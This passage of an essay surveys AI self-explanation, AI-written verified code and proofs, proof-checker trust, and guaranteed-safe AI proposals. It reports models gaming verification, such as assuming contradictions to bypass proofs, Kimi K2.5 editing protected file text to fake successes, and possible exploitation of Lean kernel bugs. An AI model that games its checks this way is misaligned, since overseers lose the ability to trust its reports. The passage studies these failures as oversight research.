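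Training can make self-descriptions more accurate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about the original, unchanged version of itself: what kind of text activates a feature, what happens to the output when researchers replace part of the internal state, and which words in the prompt mattered. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. On the first question, another language model scored how closely each description matched the reference:

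| Model writing the descriptions | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with training | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative, with training | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, with training | 64 to 74 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model, with training | 70 |

The untrained score is the best of five attempts. The larger model did better after the researchers aligned its internal states with the smaller one's. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, which lets it explain itself better than other models can. But the close relative did just as well, so the advantage may come from having similar internal states rather than from anything like introspection.

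These tests are still far from self-export. A description such as "activates on city names" identifies what one feature responds to, but not how the model uses that feature. The training also depends on the interpretability methods that self-export is supposed to make unnecessary, and the model may learn those methods' mistakes. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) lists other self-descriptions that researchers have studied, such as which requests a model would refuse and how accurate it is at mathematics. These help predict a model's behaviour, but nobody could run them in place of the model.

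### Why correct code may be enough

Supporters of self-export can reply that the code only has to be correct. A bank that needs a program to add numbers has no use for Haiku's estimate of "near 92", because ordinary addition is simpler and always right.

This is a good reply whenever people can check the code without referring to the model. For example, they can check a proposed cap set by testing whether any three of its lists add up to zero. For some programs, the model can also supply a proof that the code meets its specification. The definition in *Knowledge as Code* (2026) covers only knowledge "whose validity can be automatically checked". Novikov and colleagues similarly limit AlphaEvolve to tasks that don't require experiments by hand.

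The reply fails for skills that nobody knows how to specify. Suppose a model is good at judging whether a scan shows a tumour, and people ask it to write that skill as code. It might write a checklist from a medical textbook, leaving out whatever made the model better than the textbook. Doctors could test the checklist on labelled scans, but the test would cover only those scans, and the missing tie-break rule shows how much a sample can miss. For skills such as judging an argument or recognising a face, the model's own behaviour may be the best standard available, so it matters again whether the code matches the model. The model could also write a program that calls a neural network for the difficult part, but the system would then contain a black box again.

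Having a language model grade the program doesn't solve this, because the grades are only as trustworthy as that model. AlphaEvolve can use such grades for qualities that are hard to define, like simplicity.

A model can write a correct program and still leave out relevant things it knows. This matters most when people want to learn something new from a network. Researchers found the fragment-length signal for Alzheimer's disease by examining the internals of Pleiades, a model of DNA. Like AlphaZero and the protein models, Pleiades wasn't built to write Python. A language model could help study such networks, but it would be examining another network from outside, as Tegmark's "AI neuroscientist" was meant to do, rather than writing down its own knowledge.

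## Proving that AI-written code meets its specification

A model that writes out its knowledge as code can also try to prove that the code meets a specification, which Tegmark calls vericoding. How trustworthy this makes the code depends on how often models succeed and on what people must still assume without proof when they do.

### A small example

This is the task of finding the largest number in a list, written in Dafny. A person writes the first four lines, and the AI writes the rest:

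```dafny
method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0                                 // the list isn't empty
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> m >= s[i]   // m is at least as large as every number
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |s| && m == s[i]    // m is one of the numbers
{
  m := s[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |s|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |s|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> m >= s[i]
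    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && m == s[i]
  {
    if s[k] > m { m := s[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The program starts with the first number and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. Most programmers could write that in a minute. The `invariant` lines are the AI's contribution to the proof. They state something that stays true throughout the loop, however long the list is: `m` is the largest of the first `k` numbers. Dafny then has to establish four things:

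1. The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point `k` is 1, and `m` is the largest of one number.
2. If they hold before a pass, they still hold after it.
3. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the list, so `m` is the largest number in the whole list. That is what the `ensures` lines require.
4. The loop does end, because `k` grows by one each time and stops at the length of the list.

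Dafny passes these claims to Z3, the solver that found the flaw in the toy Pong player. If Z3 can't prove one of them, the AI gets an error message and tries again. For longer programs, finding the right invariants is usually much harder than writing the code.

The proof is only as good as the specification. Small mistakes in the first four lines have large effects:

| Mistake in the specification | What passes |
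| --- | --- |
| Leaving out "`m` is one of the numbers" | A program that ignores the signs of the numbers and returns their total |
| Leaving out "`m` is at least as large as every number" | A program that returns the first number |
| Requiring the list to be both empty and not empty | Any program, because no list meets the requirement |
| Writing "and" (`&&`) instead of "implies" (`==>`) in the first `ensures` line | Nothing, because every whole number would have to be a position in the list |

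### How often models succeed

The 12,504 specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding* come from programming exercises, software documentation and older benchmarks. One task is to add two binary numbers, as the program that MIPS extracted does. The specification requires the output to consist of 0s and 1s and to satisfy

$$\text{value}(\text{add}(x, y)) = \text{value}(x) + \text{value}(y)$$

for binary numbers of any length, whereas the Dafny proof for the extracted adder covered only ten bits.

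The benchmark uses three languages. In Dafny, the solver Z3 does much of the proof. Verus also relies on a solver, but it verifies programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, so the proof has to cover details such as numbers that overflow their storage. In Lean, the AI has to supply far more of the proof itself.

The headline success rates from 2025, from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, are the shares of tasks that at least one of nine models solved. No single model did nearly as well. The often-quoted rise in Dafny verification from 68% to 96% in about a year also relies on combined results, since it compares one model in 2024 with several together in 2025. The best single-model rate rose from 68% to 89%. That test was easier than vericoding because the program already existed and the models only had to add the hints that Dafny needed.

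Many of the benchmark's tasks are simple. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 77 textbook algorithms. They wrote matching specifications in all three languages, so that differences in the scores reflect the language and not the choice of problems. Many of the proofs involve a property of a whole data structure. For example, inserting an item into a balanced tree changes only a few links, but the proof has to show that the entire tree is still balanced.

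| Language | Vericoding benchmark, nine models together | Vericoding benchmark, best single model | AlgoVeri, best single run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43% (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) | 25% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) | 12% (GPT-5.3 Codex) |

The AlgoVeri scores count only programs that passed a second check, in which a language model judged whether the program used the algorithm the task asked for. Dafny accepted 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions, but only 40% also passed this check. Some of the rejected solutions bypassed the proof, for instance by telling the prover to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others used a simpler and slower algorithm. Their proofs were valid because the specification required the right output but set no limit on running time.

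All of these figures are probably too low for the models of late 2026. The best evidence is CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks included in the vericoding benchmark. In 2025, the nine models together solved 8% of them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each solved about 65% in the spring of 2026. On the 78 tasks without faults, they solved 90% and 92%, so CLEVER is now too easy to separate the leading models. Part of the gain came from more favorable test conditions. The 2025 models had five attempts, while the later ones worked as agents for up to an hour, with tools for searching Lean's library and checking their progress.

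CLEVER's full test also requires the AI to write the specification from an English description. Claude wrote an acceptable specification, a program and a valid proof for 151 of the 157 tasks that were possible. Two of the impossible tasks depended on unresolved mathematical conjectures. Under the benchmark's official scoring, however, Claude succeeded on at most 60 tasks.

### Specifications that people got wrong

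Most of that gap came from mistakes in CLEVER. The official scoring requires the AI to prove that its specification is equivalent to a human-written one, and Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 human specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

More than half of the faulty specifications contained slips in writing Lean. Fifteen used "and" instead of "implies", as in the example above, and 12 grouped the parts of a formula incorrectly. In 21 others, the writer had misunderstood the English description. *WybeCoder* (2026), which translated the same tasks for another verification tool, also corrected several specifications, including some that no program could satisfy.

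A proof can succeed even when the specification is faulty. Claude proved that its program met the specification on 34 of the 81 tasks where the specification, or a definition it relied on, was faulty. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks where the fault had made the specification weaker, but on only 21 of the other 64. This difference is expected, since a weaker specification is easier to meet.

Other benchmarks besides CLEVER contain faulty specifications. The vericoding benchmark paper reports that, in an inspected sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of errors in 10% of the specifications in Verina, a third benchmark. These errors occur even though the exercises are short and specialists wrote or checked many of them.

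AI could help with specifications too. Claude produced at least one acceptable specification for 159 of CLEVER's 161 descriptions, a much better record than the people had. But Claude judged which specifications were acceptable, and the researchers then looked over its reasoning. Comparing two independently written specifications also exposed about twice as many faults as trying to prove a program correct. On 13 tasks, though, the comparison failed because the English description had two reasonable meanings, and only the person who wanted the program can say which one was intended.

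### What the proofs about real software cover

Most vericoding tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code to solve. Proofs about software already in use are a harder test of the checking step, and in late 2026 AI produced several very large proofs of this kind. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about this work but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified", so the details of each claim matter.

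**Libraries that don't crash.** Fuzzing is a common way to find bugs, in which a small test program passes huge numbers of random inputs to a library and watches for crashes. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a verification firm, turned such tests into proofs. For 239 test programs covering 123 open-source libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

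EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most computers and phones use other kinds of processor, so they run different machine code translated from the same source code. The proofs also cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. Not crashing is a modest requirement, because an image library could meet it even if it displayed every photograph incorrectly.

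OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while searching for proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a serious memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its format, which is a much stronger result than showing that the code doesn't crash.

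*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title. OpenNET's figures imply roughly 33 lines of proof per machine instruction. Keles puts the total at a billion lines, but 180 million fits better with OpenNET's estimate of 600,000 lines per program.

**Signal's encryption.** Google DeepMind chose a more ambitious specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs about libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal. They cover the handshake, in which two phones agree on a secret key, and the "ratchet", which keeps replacing that key during the conversation. The proofs establish four properties:

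| Property | What it means for users |
| --- | --- |
| Handshake secrecy | Nobody else learns the key that the two phones agree on |
| Authentication | Each phone is communicating with the holder of the expected keys |
| Forward secrecy | Someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the phones have exchanged new keys |

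An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean with guidance from people. Other agents then searched for proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean confirmed that it established the approved specification. The proofs apply to the unmodified library, compiled for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. They run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody has to read them because Lean checks them. People do have to read the specifications and processor rules that the proofs rest on, about 26,000 lines (520 pages at 50 lines a page), because Lean can't check whether those are right.

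These proofs have to assume that the underlying mathematical codes are hard to break. They also don't cover the rest of the app, such as the part that displays decrypted messages.

**Signal Shot**, a project hosted by Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, has the same target. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites it as an example of efforts to verify a major application from end to end. Shortly before its launch, Lean's chief architect presented a plan that takes a different route (de Moura, 2026, *Why Lean?*). A tool called Aeneas would translate Signal's Rust code into Lean, and AI would help prove the translation correct. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) describe how SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptography library, uses the same tool on Rust code that engineers wrote without verification in mind.

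A proof about translated source code is easier to relate to the original program. But it depends on Aeneas to translate correctly, and on the Rust compiler to produce machine code that behaves like the source. Google DeepMind's proofs start from the machine code, so they avoid both assumptions but need an accurate model of the processor.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers and many personal computers. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind, and says x86 is much harder to model than RISC-V. The work is early, but it addresses one of the main gaps in Anthropic's results.

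People wrote nearly all of the software in these projects, so the proofs test whether AI can check code, not whether anyone can extract knowledge from a network. Anthropic's project included one AI-written program, an interpreter for part of Python, but public documents already describe how Python works. The proofs about extracted programs, which cover the binary adder in Dafny and the decision tree that plays toy Pong, are still tiny by comparison. The larger projects still matter for self-export, because if a powerful model wrote its knowledge as a large program, people would need this kind of checking, and Anthropic's proofs took only a few weeks.

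### What people still have to trust

A proof shows that a model of a program running on a machine meets a specification. Errors can remain in the specification, the model, anything the model leaves out, and the proof checker.

De Moura's slides include a good example of a specification that is easy to overrate. An AI translated zlib into Lean and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte and at every compression level,

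$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(\text{data})) = \text{data}.$$

The theorem guarantees that users get their data back, but a program that copied files without compressing them would also satisfy it. The AI's version passed zlib's ordinary tests too, which presumably rules this out, so both the tests and the proof are needed. The theorem covers only files that the program compressed itself, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere.

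The software that a verified program runs on can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need in order to run. The proof didn't cover the runtime. A proof about the complete machine code would have had to deal with this error, which is a strong argument for the approach that Leip and Google DeepMind took.

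A proof can also miss problems when it is about a model of the program instead of the program itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had Claude describe a piece of software in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real. But the proofs were about Claude's description, so they would miss any behaviour it left out. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification firm, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the right specification and model.

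Companies can also lead customers to think they have verified more than they have. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a firm known for verified code. The two companies dispute how serious the matter was and who behaved badly, and the account cited here is Symbolic Software's own. Still, the case is a warning that a library with a verified core can have bugs elsewhere.

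### Is 300 lines of checker enough?

Tegmark hopes to guard against a malicious AI with a checker of about 300 lines. That length is plausible for a very basic logic, but the large projects of 2026 used Lean and Rocq, which have richer logics and much longer core checkers, called kernels.

In 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have a soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept a proof of something false. De Moura published an analysis of the bug in August. Even one such flaw is serious because any statement follows from a contradiction, so an AI that found one could "prove" that any program meets any specification. People who write proofs honestly may never run into the flaw, but an AI trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted might find it. De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who warns that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

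The usual defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. Lean can export its proofs for this purpose, and a false proof would have to pass every kernel. This makes Tegmark's position much stronger than if it relied on any one program, as long as the kernels don't share a mistake and somebody runs them.

Checking an AI's Lean proof also involves work that no kernel does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, sets out questions to ask before believing such a proof. One is whether the Lean statement matches the claim in words. The post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

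```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so it is false. This kind of mismatch also happens in practice. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. An AI may also change the statement while working on the proof. In early runs of the CLEVER audit, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file that it was supposed to leave alone, and some of these edits turned failures into apparent successes. Sosso and colleagues then added an automatic check that restored the original text.

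The code may also fail to compile on someone else's computer. Anthropic asked the post's writer to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The writer's machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If few people can afford the hardware to repeat a check, everyone else has to trust their results.

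The statement being proved can be too long to check by eye. The company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. A successful proof is much weaker evidence that a software specification is right, because the most likely mistake is to leave out a requirement, which makes the proof easier, as it did for Claude on CLEVER's weakened specifications.

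## Theoretical limits on extraction and on proof

Better tools and more careful specifications would prevent many of the failures described so far, but some theoretical arguments suggest that other failures would remain no matter how good the tools became.

### Knowledge with no short description

The description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short description, since one line of Python can print them. A program that prints the results of a million coin flips will almost certainly have to contain more or less the whole list. This follows from counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than those strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

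Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, illustrate the idea with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. For Go, nobody has found a compact set of rules that plays well, although people have long tried to distil the game into books. Their argument about networks runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a system in a useful way, people need a compact description of it.
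2. Most of what a capable network knows comes from the world, by way of its training data.
3. Much of the world consists of details that don't follow from anything simpler. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children often hold them.
4. So a network that copes well with such a world probably has no compact description, and people can't understand it in the way they understand the hundred or so lines of code that define and train it.

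In 2019, researchers couldn't readily compress networks that classify photographs to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed networks weren't readable. Lillicrap and Kording expect more general systems to be even harder to compress, which is in tension with Tegmark's conjecture that the extractable share of a system's knowledge grows with its intelligence. They also accept that people may one day understand such networks, just as other seemingly impossible things have become possible.

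The first premise is the weakest. A telephone directory has no short description, but anyone can look up a number in it. A program made up mostly of facts could be readable in the same way, even if nobody could keep all of it in mind.

People also want a description that is quick to run and easy to follow, not just short. A few lines of code could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, but they would never finish. AlphaZero's network has a fairly short description too. Because it learned from its own games, the training code and the random numbers it used are enough, in principle, to reproduce every weight. The counting argument doesn't show when a description exists that is short, quick to run and easy to follow.

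Lillicrap and Kording still give a good reason to doubt that anyone will replace an image classifier or a language model with a page of equations. Their argument is weak for simple phenomena such as gravity, and it doesn't rule out replacing a network with a very long program that only machines check.

A system that starts as a readable learning program may still become hard to read as it learns. Its programmers could type in the fact that bicycles have two wheels, but they would also have to type in millions of other facts. If the system learned the fact instead, it would store it somewhere in whatever it built from its data, which could be as hard to read as a network's weights. Understanding the learning program then wouldn't explain the system's particular decisions, just as the rules of chess don't explain why a grandmaster chose a particular move. Clean code could still help designers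 rule out certain failures, but they would be relying on the system's objective, and readable code doesn't make an objective safe.

In 2006 Shane Legg proved a related theorem about programs that predict the next bit in a sequence. For any such predictor, a second program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the opposite bit. The predictor gets every bit wrong, although the second program is only slightly longer than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself. But the sequence in the proof is constructed to defeat one particular predictor. Ordinary data presumably isn't, so a simple learning program can still predict it very well.

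### The cost of finding a circuit

A network may contain a small, readable mechanism that takes far too long to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how hard various searches for such mechanisms are. Its theorems cover multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also form part of every transformer. A circuit here is a subset of the neurons and the connections between them. One typical problem is to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input.

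The obvious method is to try every subset. A network of 100 neurons has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ subsets of 20, so checking them all at a billion per second would take about 17,000 years. A faster method might exist, but the problem is NP-hard, which means any method that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproved.

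An earlier paper shows where the difficulty comes from. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, start from a classic NP-hard problem, which is to find $k$ people in a large crowd who all know each other. They convert the crowd into a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a sufficient circuit with

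$$k + \frac{k(k-1)}{2} + 2$$

neurons exists exactly when the group does. For a group of four, that means four people, six pairs and two extra neurons, or 12 in total. Anyone who could always find small circuits quickly could therefore also find these groups quickly.

The 2025 paper covers many more searches. In this table, "fast" means that the time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size:

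| What to find | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small circuit that reproduces the output | NP-hard | Harder still |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that appears in every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it can't do without | Fast | Unknown |
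| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |

The problem in the top row gets harder when the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, there are about $10^{15}$ cases. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits match a network on test data but not elsewhere. Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small doesn't make a small sufficient circuit easier to find, and neither does accepting one slightly larger than the smallest.

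All these results are about the worst case. A network that encodes a puzzle about acquaintances is very different from one that has learned to close quotation marks, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Researchers can also encourage such structure, as Gao and colleagues did by training models with few connections. Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful, and say that the evidence so far is against ordinary networks having it. But they also point out that the single-input problems can be translated into logic puzzles, and that good solvers exist for these and often work well on problems that are hard in theory.

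Finding a sufficient circuit is also easier if only one of its neurons has to be indispensable. One can remove the network's neurons one by one, in any order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron must change the answer. A binary search finds such a point in about ten tests for a network of 1,000 neurons. The neurons present just before that removal form the circuit, though hundreds of them may do nothing useful.

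Adolfi and colleagues conclude from the earlier results that insights inside a network could be as hard to discover as those from ordinary research. This goes further than the theorems, which imply that no method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network if the usual conjectures are right. But extraction rarely needs the smallest circuit. The D-RASP decompiler, for example, pruned its networks by trial and adjustment, which doesn't guarantee a minimal result, and still produced short programs.

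### Why no checker can judge every program

Formal verification has a limit that doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose that someone had written a function `halts` that always gave the right answer. They could then write this:

```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):      # if the checker predicts that this stops...
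        while True:          # ...run forever
            pass
```

If `halts` returns "true", the program runs forever, and if it returns "false", the program stops. Either way `halts` is wrong, so it can't exist.

The same limit applies to almost any specification of what a program does. Suppose a program first runs another program $P$ and then sorts a list correctly. It meets the specification for sorting only if $P$ stops, so a procedure that could decide whether any given program sorts correctly could also solve Turing's problem.

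This rules out a universal judge, but vericoding doesn't need one. The AI chooses which program to write, so it can avoid programs that are hard to prove anything about. This loop, for instance, looks harmless:

```python
while n != 1:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3*n + 1
```

Proving that the Collatz loop stops for every positive whole number would prove the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. A programmer who only needs a loop that stops can add a counter that ends it after a million passes, which makes the proof trivial. A checker that accepts only programs with valid proofs will reject some correct programs, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for never accepting an incorrect one.

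A program that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, build their proposal on it because proofs are much easier to check than to find. Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack. If each step of a proof involved a choice between two options, there would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, candidates with 100 steps, but checking any one of them would take only 100 steps.

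The search is more manageable if the proof splits into parts. Two 50-step proofs involve $2^{50} + 2^{50}$ candidates in total, about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to find such splits because good programmers already divide their programs into pieces and have an informal reason why each piece works. The large software proofs of 2026 suggest they were right to be optimistic about the search.

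But checking a proof is easy only relative to its length, and some true statements have no short proofs. The argument also holds only if the proved statement is the one people care about, which is much harder to ensure when the statement is about the physical world.

### Guarantees about the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to control machines as well as software. They propose hardware that physically can't run a program or carry out an action without a valid proof that it meets a specification. Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to make and release a virus. Under their proposal, several barriers would stand in the way:

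- Software for designing molecules wouldn't output a design without a proof that it is safe for humans.
- Computer chips wouldn't run uncertified AI programs.
- DNA synthesis machines and drones wouldn't operate without their own proofs of safety.

They would start by protecting nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

The example also shows the main difficulty, which is that nobody has a mathematical definition of "safe for humans" that would cover every molecule. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that much of the early benefit would come from requirements that are easier to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

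They also argue that provable safety is the only way to control artificial general intelligence. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful enough AI may find it. The first step is sound for a fully specified computer, but the second is weaker, because even a powerful AI may be very unlikely to find that way. In their own example of access to a computer, if the credential is a secret 128-bit key, an intruder could guess it, so the strict requirement that no intruder can get in is false and has no proof. But the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in $3 \times 10^{38}$, and intelligence doesn't improve it. So a system can be safe enough in practice without the perfect safety that their argument requires.

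Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader family of proposals that allows for probabilities. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. Every version has three components, which already appeared on a small scale in the proof about the decision tree that plays toy Pong:

| Component | What it does | In toy Pong | For an AI that designs drugs |
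| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings | Equations for the next position of the ball and paddle | A model of how molecules affect the body |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The ball is always on its way back within 40 steps | A limit on how harmful a molecule may be |
| Verifier | Proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or limits the chance that it doesn't | The solver Z3 | A proof, or an upper bound on the probability of exceeding the limit |

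The AI can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are acceptable. These proposals therefore depend less on extraction than Tegmark's own programme does. But people have to trust the world model, ideally because they can understand it, and extraction might help to produce a model they understand.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would offer. Black-box simulators rank near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The specifications they consider range from the general impressions of human judges to a complete account of what people want in every context. They accept that writing specifications gets harder as an AI's tasks become more open-ended. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, for example,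 would require a model of what happens to people who follow its advice.

In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson objected that proving something about a model of the world doesn't prove it about the world itself. He argued that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems far too complicated to model accurately, such as human bodies and societies, and that nobody can measure their starting conditions precisely enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar, earlier doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

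Goertzel's objection seems less serious, because the physics of everyday conditions is very well established. Dickson's is harder to answer, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to predict whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

They had already replied to the general worry about complexity in several ways. One is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least

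$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

This guarantee isn't overstated, but it can weaken quickly. With an error rate of one in a million per step and one step per second, the guaranteed probability is about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. The formula also requires knowing $\epsilon$, which is hardest in the unfamiliar situations where a guarantee would be most useful.

People's behaviour is especially hard to predict, so the model could allow a set of possible actions, and the proof would have to show that the system is safe for all of them. For example, a self-driving car might have to be safe whatever a nearby pedestrian does, up to some maximum running speed. But if the set is too large, staying parked may be the only behaviour that can be proved safe.

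Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate models of the world must be possible, but I don't think this follows.

An attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. Their last reply is better, that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and people may trust it more because a proof is attached.

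By late 2026, progress was concentrated on the parts that need the simplest world models. In the proofs about Signal's encryption, the world model includes little more than a processor and an attacker with limited computing power. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped for this kind of early success in cybersecurity. None of the year's large software proofs covers effects on people or living cells, so they don't answer Dickson's objection.

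### The limits of translation

Every specification starts as something a person wants, and someone has to translate it into formal language. This is easy for simple statements. In an example from *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), $x > 0$ is a faithful translation of "x is positive" and $x < 0$ isn't. But other statements have more than one reasonable meaning, as some of CLEVER's descriptions did. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) therefore defines a correct translation only relative to a chosen standard of equivalence, and notes that formal languages usually can't capture all of the original meaning. Researchers haven't settled on one standard, according to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026).

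Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They question whether a proof checked in Lean shows that the accompanying argument in ordinary language is correct, but they don't dispute the checked theorem.

In one example, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 instead of 1 at $x = 0$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted the new proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

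Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. To control a certain function's derivatives up to order $m$, the paper uses derivatives of another function up to order $m+4$, while the corresponding Lean result needs order $m+5$ and is therefore weaker. This means the Lean proof doesn't verify every step in the paper. It doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem, which Lean checked by its own route, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

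Their impossibility theorem uses a statement that looks trivial. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial $p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k)$ and defines $N$ as the smallest $n$ for which $p = 0$ has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines $r = 1/(N+1)$ and observes that

$$(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1.$$

The algebra is correct, but the statement makes sense only if $N$ exists. For $p = x_1 + x_2 - n$, no such $N$ exists, because $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ is a solution for every $n$. A standard Lean function for "the smallest number such that" returns 0 when there is no such number. A translation that uses it therefore sets $r = 1$ without warning, and Lean accepts the proof.

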